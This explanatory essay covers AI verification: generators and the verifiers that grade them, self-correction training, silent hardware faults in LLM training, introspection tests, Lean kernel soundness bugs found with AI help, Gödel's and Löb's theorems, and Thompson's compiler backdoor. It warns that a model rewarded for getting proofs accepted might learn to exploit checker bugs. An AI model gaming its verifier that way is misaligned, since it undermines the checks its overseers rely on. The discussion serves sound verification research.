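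DeepSeek's generator and verifier also have a common origin. In each round, the generator started from the current verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both roles. The first verifiers were trained to match human experts' grades, but the last two rounds had no new human labels. The final verifier graded the tests on in-house problems and repeated refinement, so these tests cannot reveal errors that it shares with the generator. They show mainly that the generator got better at earning high scores from that verifier.

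Training with an answer key limits this problem, because a model earns nothing for agreeing with its own wrong answer. But Zhang's model still accepted 60 of its 82 errors, and Yu's models became more lenient when rewarded only for final answers. A model's high agreement with its own answers is therefore weak evidence that it checks them reliably, even when its training data contained correct answers.

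Using separate models to generate and verify answers might reduce the overlap in their errors. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier together, starting from different Qwen models, and tests the verifier on competition solutions with known errors. This is a better test than having the verifier grade the generator's answers, but it may miss errors that both models have come to share. To find those, researchers would need to get outside labels for the generator's latest answers and track how often the verifier accepts wrong ones as training continues.

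### Beyond problems with an answer key

Chen and colleagues tested mainly mathematical reasoning and leave open whether their results hold for planning or questions about images. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a study of disagreement, gives some reason for doubt. Models answered 327 questions and then saw a challenger's answer and reasoning. They had to decide whether the challenger was right and give a final answer.

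Before any further training, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B tended to give in to a challenger, whether or not the challenger was right. When Qwen3-8B had been wrong and the challenger right, it ended with the right answer 84% of the time. But when it had been right and the challenger wrong, it kept its answer only 53% of the time. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 93% and 25%.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained copies of both models in several ways. One method rewarded only accuracy, one gave the model a second pass over its answer, and another trained it to judge its answer before committing to it. All three produced better first answers, but the models still gave up right answers about as often as before. A version of SCoRe did no better. Judging one's own answer and resisting someone else's bad argument both require telling right answers from wrong ones, but training on the first did not carry over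 to the second.

Training on the task itself did help. In Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is right and answers again. The reward penalizes giving up a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. Compared with the three ordinary methods, this training reduced the share of right answers that the models gave up by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. The improvement held against challengers not used in training, including stronger ones.

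Self-Disagreement still needs a stored answer to every training question. There is no such answer to why a company's sales fell, so training can't use one to reward the model's explanation or its verdict. Experts could grade explanations, as they graded DeepSeek's first proofs, and a verifier could learn from their grades. Experts can usually agree on whether a step in a proof follows from the one before, but they would probably agree less often on why sales fell. The verifier would also learn the experts' shared mistakes along with their knowledge.

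## Can an AI system notice faults in the hardware and software that run it?

Large AI models train and run on thousands of specialized chips, and some of these chips silently corrupt data, as ordinary processors do. Engineers can check for such faults from outside the model by repeating calculations or comparing machines, which already works fairly well for some faults. A model might also be able to report that something is wrong, based on the text it has written or its internal state. The evidence on such reports is newer and comes from experiments that imitate hardware faults only loosely.

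### Training on defective machines

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the loss. An optimizer then changes the weights slightly. A wrong number at any point in this process can end up in the weights.

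Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied its effects in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results as each other, so any difference within a pair came from a defect.

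The team first compared single computations, overwriting the defective machine's results each time so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 3% of the numbers from the forward pass of one component were wrong, but on most machines the share was below one in 60,000. The errors came in bursts, and some were more than 100 times as large as the correct value.

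Next, the team let errors build up within each training step and corrected the weights after it. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they finally trained without any corrections, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The drift was similar in rate on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others, so a few errors seem to be enough to lead training to different weights.

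A defective machine can change how a model trains without making the model worse. When the team trained an existing model further on sets of questions, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The differences in their answers were no larger than those caused by reordering the training data. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training on one question set, and the resulting model got every question wrong.

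The loss is therefore an unreliable sign of these errors, and closer monitoring can make them less frequent. One machine seldom made errors when the team compared results after every computation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared them only once per step. Ma and colleagues think the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chips. Similarly, Alibaba's engineers found that more efficient test software kept a processor too cool to produce errors.

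### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which takes 43% to 97% of the running time, according to figures cited in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026). In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published algorithm-based fault tolerance, a method of checking matrix multiplication by adding rows and columns of sums to the matrices.

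The example of Freivalds' check used the matrices *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. If *A* is given a third row containing its column sums, (4, 6), and *B* a third column containing its row sums, (11, 15), multiplying the enlarged matrices gives both the ordinary product and its checksums.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
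| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

If a fault turns 50 into 51, the second row adds up to 94 instead of 93 and the second column to 73 instead of 72. The wrong entry must be where that row and column cross, and it must be 1 too large. The sums are therefore enough to detect, locate and correct a single error, but they can miss several errors that cancel out. For example, [[20, 21], [42, 51]] has four wrong entries but the same row and column sums. Freivalds' random vectors would eventually expose this, though a fault is unlikely to produce such a pattern.

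Rounding is a bigger problem. The check has to allow some mismatch, as it does when multiplying back to check a division. This allowance grows with the number of products in each sum and with the coarseness of the number format. Developers often train models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. For sums of 4,096 products in this format, the usual formula allows a mismatch 16 times as large as the largest possible checksum, so the check would catch only enormous errors.

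Ma and colleagues therefore tested a version of the check with 32-bit numbers. It raised frequent alarms on one defective machine but few or none on the others. The errors may have been smaller than the allowance, or the extra work may have reduced the load on the chips and so prevented errors. Altenbernd and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the errors occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

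### Which errors last

Researchers cannot choose where a real defect causes errors, so two studies from 2026 injected errors into healthy machines. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the numbers entering a chip's matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its digits. Only flips in the exponent, which multiply or divide the number by a power of two, had a measurable effect on the loss.

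Errors in the backward pass did the most damage because they go straight into the weight update. Clipping, a common safeguard, scales down any gradient that is too large. But if an error makes the gradient's size infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero. The optimizer then continues in the direction of earlier steps without using the current data. If thousands of chips share the work, an error on one could waste the step for all of them.

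An error's immediate effect on training can be a poor guide to its lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) measured both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end of training. In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys, which a model uses to decide how much each token should draw on earlier ones, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Errors in the values, which carry the information that tokens draw on, caused larger jumps that soon faded.

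The model converts its comparisons of queries and keys into proportions between 0 and 1, so even a wildly wrong comparison produces no unusually large numbers later on for a monitor to detect. The model still draws on the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

Altenbernd and colleagues found almost no lasting effect from errors in the forward pass. This can be reconciled with the result from Xia and colleagues, who corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time and compared the damage with the differences between error-free runs, which were less than 0.0005 in the final loss.

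### Repeating a training step

Altenbernd and colleagues propose a detector that monitors the size of the weight updates. If the size changes much more than it usually did early in training, the system repeats the latest step. The detector becomes more sensitive if the gradient jumps at the same time. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with errors starting about once every 100 steps and lasting up to five steps.

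| Model size (parameters) | No errors | Errors | Errors, with suspicious steps repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the errors set training back by about 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Repeating steps recovered all the lost progress, and the detector slowed training by only about 1%. But the researchers switched the errors off while repeating a step, whereas on a defective chip the error could recur. They expect the repeated step to usually give a different result, because the chip does not always schedule its work in the same way, but repeating the step would not help if the error is consistent.

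Xia and colleagues protect against each kind of error differently. Their system computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other errors in the forward pass, it measures how much each part of the network changes the size of the numbers passing through it, and compares each chip with the others. If either check fails, it repeats the step, again with the errors switched off.

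In the backward pass, the system makes errors less harmful instead of looking for them. Gradients are usually tiny, so some of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the number larger. Suppose a gradient is 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. Flipping one of its exponent bits multiplies it by 65,536, which gives 1/16. If the system first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, this one becomes 1/32 and the same bit becomes a 1, so flipping it divides the number by 65,536. The system divides by 2¹⁵ again before updating the weights, so the error only makes one tiny gradient smaller. Scaling does not help with flips in the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in every number below 2.

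Together, the three protections kept training close to an error-free run and slowed it by 2% to 7%. The comparison between chips raised no false alarms in 200 error-free steps on either of two models. It caught 41 of 48 errors that corrupted 100,000 numbers on one model and 32 of 48 on the other, but only 17 and 7 of the errors that corrupted ten numbers. Training survived these small errors mainly because of the change to the gradients.

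In the same tests, the detector that monitors weight updates slowed training by 11% to 12%, and about 60% of the damage from small errors remained. Its designers had reported much better results. Each team chose the errors for its own tests, so neither comparison shows which method would work better on real defects.

A consistent error would also pass the query and key check. Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare machine repeat a different machine's share of the work at each step and compare the gradients. This can catch consistent errors, but it takes more hardware. Google used standby machines in a similar way when training Gemini.

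### Three bugs in a running model

Faults can also affect a trained model while it answers questions. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a study in which random bit flips damaged language models' answers more than researchers had expected, and larger models were no more resistant. Software faults can do this too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that worsened its Claude models' answers in August and September of that year.

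| Fault | Effect on answers | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Lower quality, often repeatedly for the same user | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Three models, for four to nine days |
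| A compiler bug affected the search for the most probable tokens | The best token sometimes dropped out | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. To save time, the software used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens, and for some workloads this method returned completely wrong results. When a model was asked for the capital of Australia, for example, "Canberra" might be missing from the list, so the model would output another word. An earlier workaround for a related problem had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

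Anthropic tests its models on sets of questions before releasing changes, but these tests did not show the problem, partly because the scores are noisy. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, a fault that ruined 0.8% of its answers would lower its score by about three correct answers, while chance typically moves the score by about nine.

Faults in the hardware or software can also go unnoticed because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a fault puts a wrong word into a chain of thought and the model then corrects it, a test that checks only the final answer records a success. The correction can hide the fault, much as a majority vote among three circuits hides the failure of one. Logging corrections as well as checking answers might reveal the fault sooner.

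Complaints from users led to the investigation. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. A model might also notice a stray Thai word in its own answer. But if a fault drops the most probable token and the token chosen instead fits the sentence, the text may contain no sign of the fault. The model could then detect it only from its internal state.

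### Asking a model about its internal state

Researchers have tested whether models can notice changes to their internal state by making such changes deliberately. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's internal state just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread". Lindsey subtracted the average state for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its internal state and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

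The model succeeded if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

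Training affects how reliable these reports are. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on openly available models. Before Google's Gemma 3 27B was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injected thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. After that training, it made no false claims. The study traced the trained model's reports to features that produce "no" by default, and to features earlier in its processing that respond to an injection and suppress this default.

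Removing the pattern that makes the trained model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%. Models may therefore be able to detect more than they normally report. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including one it had not seen in training.

A model can detect that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When concepts were injected at Qwen's most sensitive layer, it reported a thought in 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials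 without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

Some of these reports may still reflect a tendency to say yes. At one setting where Qwen often reported injections, it also reported in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects something real. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

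### Why an injected concept is not a hardware fault

An injected concept is a pattern the model already uses, and researchers add it at successive tokens. A hardware fault may instead change a few numbers for a moment, without forming a meaningful pattern. The closest test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used random patterns. Opus 4.1 detected none of these until they were about four times as strong as the concepts in the main test, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Random patterns also differ from a flipped bit because they change the whole internal state at once.

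In the question itself, Lindsey also told the model what to look for. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of its answers in the 50 injection trials suggested that it had noticed the injection. In ordinary use, nobody would ask a model such a question when a fault occurred.

A corrupted internal state can also make a model treat an error as intentional. In another experiment, researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal state before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. It was judging its output against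 an internal state that contained the same error.

False alarms matter too, because faults are rare. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 1,000, and a model reports 20% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of good answers. In 100,000 answers, it would report 20 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 2% of its reports would be right. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials does not rule out a 1% false alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 3%.

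A fault during training would be even harder for a model to report. It changes the weights the model will use from then on, and the model has no record of what they would have been without the fault. Ma and colleagues could measure the drift only because a healthy machine had trained the same model alongside the defective one.

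## Can a reasoning system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules, so a language model that writes proofs for it does not have to check its own work. Users must still trust the rules and the program that applies them. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Because a sound system must be consistent, such a system cannot prove its own soundness either.

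### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and HOL Light have a small kernel that applies the rules of logic, and much more code that helps people find proofs. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines long, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. In HOL Light, a theorem is a special kind of data that only the kernel can create. For example, the kernel can combine the theorems "if A then B" and "A" into the theorem "B". Suppose a program has the theorems "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" and "6 is even", and tries to derive "6 is divisible by 4" from them. No kernel rule allows this step, so the program gets no theorem.

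In Lean, a large program called the elaborator turns what the user wrote into a complete proof in a minimal language, and the kernel checks the result. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (Carneiro and Wieser, 2024), Mario Carneiro describes the kernel as a backup in case the elaborator has a bug.

It therefore doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a person, a search program or a language model. Bad proofs take time to check, but if the rules and the kernel are correct, the kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. DeepSeekMath-V2's trained verifier, which graded proofs written in ordinary prose, gave no such guarantee.

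### What the kernel's verdict depends on

Trusting a formal proof requires trusting the proof checker's kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, the processor that runs it, the axioms, and the formal statement of the theorem.

Lean has three standard axioms, but users can add others, including one that asserts the theorem they want. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore include checking whether a proof uses only the standard axioms and whether the build process compiles the file containing it.

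A valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly writes that at least one of the two numbers must be prime, the proof is trivial, because 100 is 2 + 98 and the same works for any even number above 2. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

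Kernels can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report. A kernel that accepts a contradiction can accept a proof of any statement. If A and not-A are both theorems, then "A or B" follows from A for any statement B, and since not-A rules out A, B follows.

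Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's kernel has been written in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. This protects well against accidents, but less well against a prover that looks for bugs, because it can exploit a different bug in each checker. Lean's release notes (2026) explain that nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the kernel's bug, but that Kumar wrote one proof that exploited both this bug and a different one in nanoda, so both checkers would have accepted it.

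Language models now help find such bugs. Patrick Hulin had found another a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1, and the notes for September list three more from AI adversarial testing. Harrison argued in the slides for *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) that bugs in provers were unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, and that mistakes in the specification were more likely. This argument was reasonable when people wrote the proofs and were not trying to fool the kernel, but a model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might learn to exploit a bug.

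### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 main results had formal proofs, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained two days later.

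OpenAI withdrew the other three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

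Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, as Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, nobody had confirmed the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. One number theorist, whose own work the result simplifies, did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

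We can't tell from the three withdrawals how many of the other manuscripts are wrong, because nobody has reported checking a random sample of them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) put this question to another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". We can't infer much from that answer because we don't know how often the model rejects correct proofs of this difficulty.

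A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

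### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain points where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero all lie on one line. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read. Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

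The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. They applied four criteria that Buzzard had published a week earlier.

| What must be right | How the communities checked it |
| --- | --- |
| The formal statement | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had reviewed it |
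| The build | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof |
| The theorem proved | Two tools compared it with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The checkers read an exported copy containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

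This is strong evidence. A false proof could pass only if each of these checkers had a bug that let it through. The statement is also short, and other people wrote it beforehand, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A result that needs new definitions would be harder to trust, since each definition could be wrong.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities describe this guarantee as "relative to set theory", the usual foundation of mathematics, so it holds only if the set theory used in the proof is right. Such a proof needs an assumption of this kind because of Gödel's theorem.

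### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to a theory *T* under these conditions:

- A program can check whether something is a proof in *T*.
- *T* contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs and reason about them.
- *T* is consistent.

The theorem is that *T* then cannot prove Con(*T*), the usual formal statement that no proof in *T* ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, is strong enough for the theorem to apply, and so is Lean.

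We can see why by giving every proof a number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of digits. "*T* proves A" then becomes a claim about numbers, that some number encodes a proof of A. Gödel constructed a sentence *G* that *T* proves to be equivalent to "*T* does not prove *G*". The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose *T* proves *G*. Since a proof can be checked, *T* also proves that *T* proves *G*. But *G* is equivalent to the opposite, so *T* proves a contradiction. If *T* is consistent, it therefore does not prove *G*.
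2. *T* can carry out the first step itself. It therefore proves "if *T* is consistent, then *T* does not prove *G*", which is equivalent to "if *T* is consistent, then *G*".
3. If *T* could prove its own consistency, it could combine that with the second step to prove *G*. By the first step, it would then be inconsistent.

The phrase "in the usual way" matters because the result can change if we define proof differently. Suppose we count a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller or equal number. *T* can then show that it never "proves" 0 = 1, because a known proof that 0 is not 1 disqualifies any proof of 0 = 1 with an equal or larger number. But this shows only that the definition excludes proofs of 0 = 1, and an inconsistent theory would also pass.

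An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If we accepted a theory that meets the first two conditions whenever it proved its own consistency, every inconsistent theory would pass, so the false acceptance rate *a* would be 1. By Gödel's theorem, every consistent theory would fail, so the false rejection rate *r* would also be 1. Reversing the verdict works better, as it does for any check where *a* + *r* is above 1, because a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

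Consistency is also weaker than soundness. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Adding that statement as an axiom therefore gives a theory that is consistent but proves something false.

A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent, as set theory does for Peano arithmetic. This is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts Peano arithmetic, because set theory assumes more.

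### Löb's theorem

A system could treat its own proofs as reliable without asserting its consistency by adopting, for each statement A, the principle "if A is provable in this system, then A is true". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like those above can prove this principle for a particular A only if it can already prove A.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves A, then A". Adding not-A to *T* as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that *T* does not prove A. But if *T* does not prove A, adding not-A causes no contradiction, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so not-A contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves A.

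A theory that proved the principle for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The principle for 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, so Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's.

Suppose a program may act only on what it can prove, and a copy of it reports that it has proved an action safe. The program can check the proof if the copy supplies it. Without the proof, the program would need the principle that whatever the copy proves is true, and it cannot prove this in general about a system that reasons exactly as it does. Its designers could add the principle as a new axiom. The program could then rely on unseen proofs in the old system, but not on unseen proofs that use the new axiom. Adding another axiom to cover those would create the same problem for proofs that use that axiom.

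### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem does not apply to some weak theories of arithmetic. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Dan Willard constructed such theories that are consistent and can prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. They can still express that 3 × 4 is 12, since 12 divided by 4 is 3, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

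Gödel's argument needs very large numbers, because a proof about other proofs has to encode them as numbers. A theory that cannot prove these numbers exist cannot carry out the second step, but it also lacks some basic arithmetic. Some of Willard's theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they rule out only contradictions that arise from a restricted form of proof. To rule out contradictions from ordinary proofs, a theory must do without even the claim that every number has a next one.

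The consistency proofs in Willard's theories are also trivial, because each theory has an axiom asserting that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. The hard part was showing that this axiom causes no contradiction, which Willard did in ordinary mathematics, outside the theories. An inconsistent theory could contain such an axiom too, so the evidence for consistency comes from Willard's argument, not from the theory's own proof.

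### What a prover can still prove about itself

Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from finding particular errors. If its rules allow a contradiction, a program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of one, which anyone can check. Kumar's Collatz proof similarly revealed a bug in Lean, though without an exhaustive search. The theorem also doesn't prevent a system from proving that its software follows its rules, since this is a weaker claim than that the rules are consistent.

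Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, leaving out the rules for making definitions. He wrote two proofs, and in each he avoided Gödel's theorem by making the proving system stronger than the system it was proving things about. In the first, he removed the axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite collection exists, from the logic he was studying. Ordinary HOL Light can prove this reduced logic consistent. In the second, he kept the full logic but gave the prover an extra axiom, which supplies a collection large enough to represent everything in HOL Light's logic.

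HOL Light could prove these results even if its logic were inconsistent. They are still useful, because someone writing an honest soundness proof has to show that each rule leads only from true statements to true ones. That person would probably get stuck at a faulty rule, unless they stumbled on a way to use the contradiction. Harrison's proof is therefore good evidence against ordinary mistakes in the kernel, but much weaker evidence against a prover that is trying to deceive.

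In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's work to cover definitions. They also produced a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language, and proved that it follows the verified rules. Harrison had verified only a model of the kernel's code.

Milawa, which Jared Davis built for a 2009 dissertation, extends itself in stages. It starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only very small steps, which makes long proofs impractical. The user then writes a more powerful checker and uses the simple one to verify that anything the new checker accepts can also be proved in small steps. Milawa can then switch to the new checker and use it to verify the next. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because each stage proves only that the original rules can prove everything the new checker accepts, not that those rules are sound. Davis and Magnus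 Myreen later proved that the original rules are sound in another proof assistant, and extended the result to the machine code that runs Milawa.

Lean is harder to verify because its rules are more complicated. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean, which made it possible to prove theorems about the checker's code. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, which is written in C++. A later version of the paper reports proofs that parts of the kernel are correct, and a soundness bug that was found during the work and has since been fixed. As of January 2026, nobody had formalized a proof that Lean's rules are sound, which was the project's main task, according to the talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). The bugs found the following summer show that a kernel thousands of people relied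 on could still contain errors.

### A change that the source code does not show

Even a correct kernel needs a compiler to translate its source code into the machine code that the processor runs. In the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could hide a malicious change from everyone who reads the compiler's source code.

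Thompson's example was the Unix program that checks passwords at login. He first altered the compiler to recognize this program and make it accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice the alteration, so he added a second one, which recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations whenever it was compiled. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source. The compiled compiler still contained them in its machine code, and it inserted them into each new compiler it built from the clean source.

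Having the compiler compile itself and comparing the result with the original would not reveal the alteration, because the two would match, just as the faulty processor's decrypted text matched the original message. The altered compiler could also recognize a proof checker and make it accept false proofs.

In 2005 David A. Wheeler proposed a test that uses a second, independent compiler. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's clean source code into a new compiler. The new compiler's machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the two original compilers translate programs differently. But it was made from the clean source, so it should behave as that source specifies. The new compiler then translates the same source again. If the suspect is unaltered and came from that source, the result should match the suspect's machine code bit for bit. If the suspect contains Thompson's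 alterations, the result will lack them and the two will differ.

The second compiler may have bugs or even malicious changes, as long as they do not affect this comparison in the same way as any in the first. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone can now usefully check the compiler by reading its source, though the match does not replace that reading.

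Kumar (2016) describes another way to deal with the problem, using a verified compiler for the CakeML language and a verified theorem-prover kernel designed to run on it. Running the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant produced machine code and a proof that this code does what the source prescribes. Because no ordinary compiler translated the source, none could have inserted anything into the machine code. But the proof assistant still relied on an ordinary compiler and processor.
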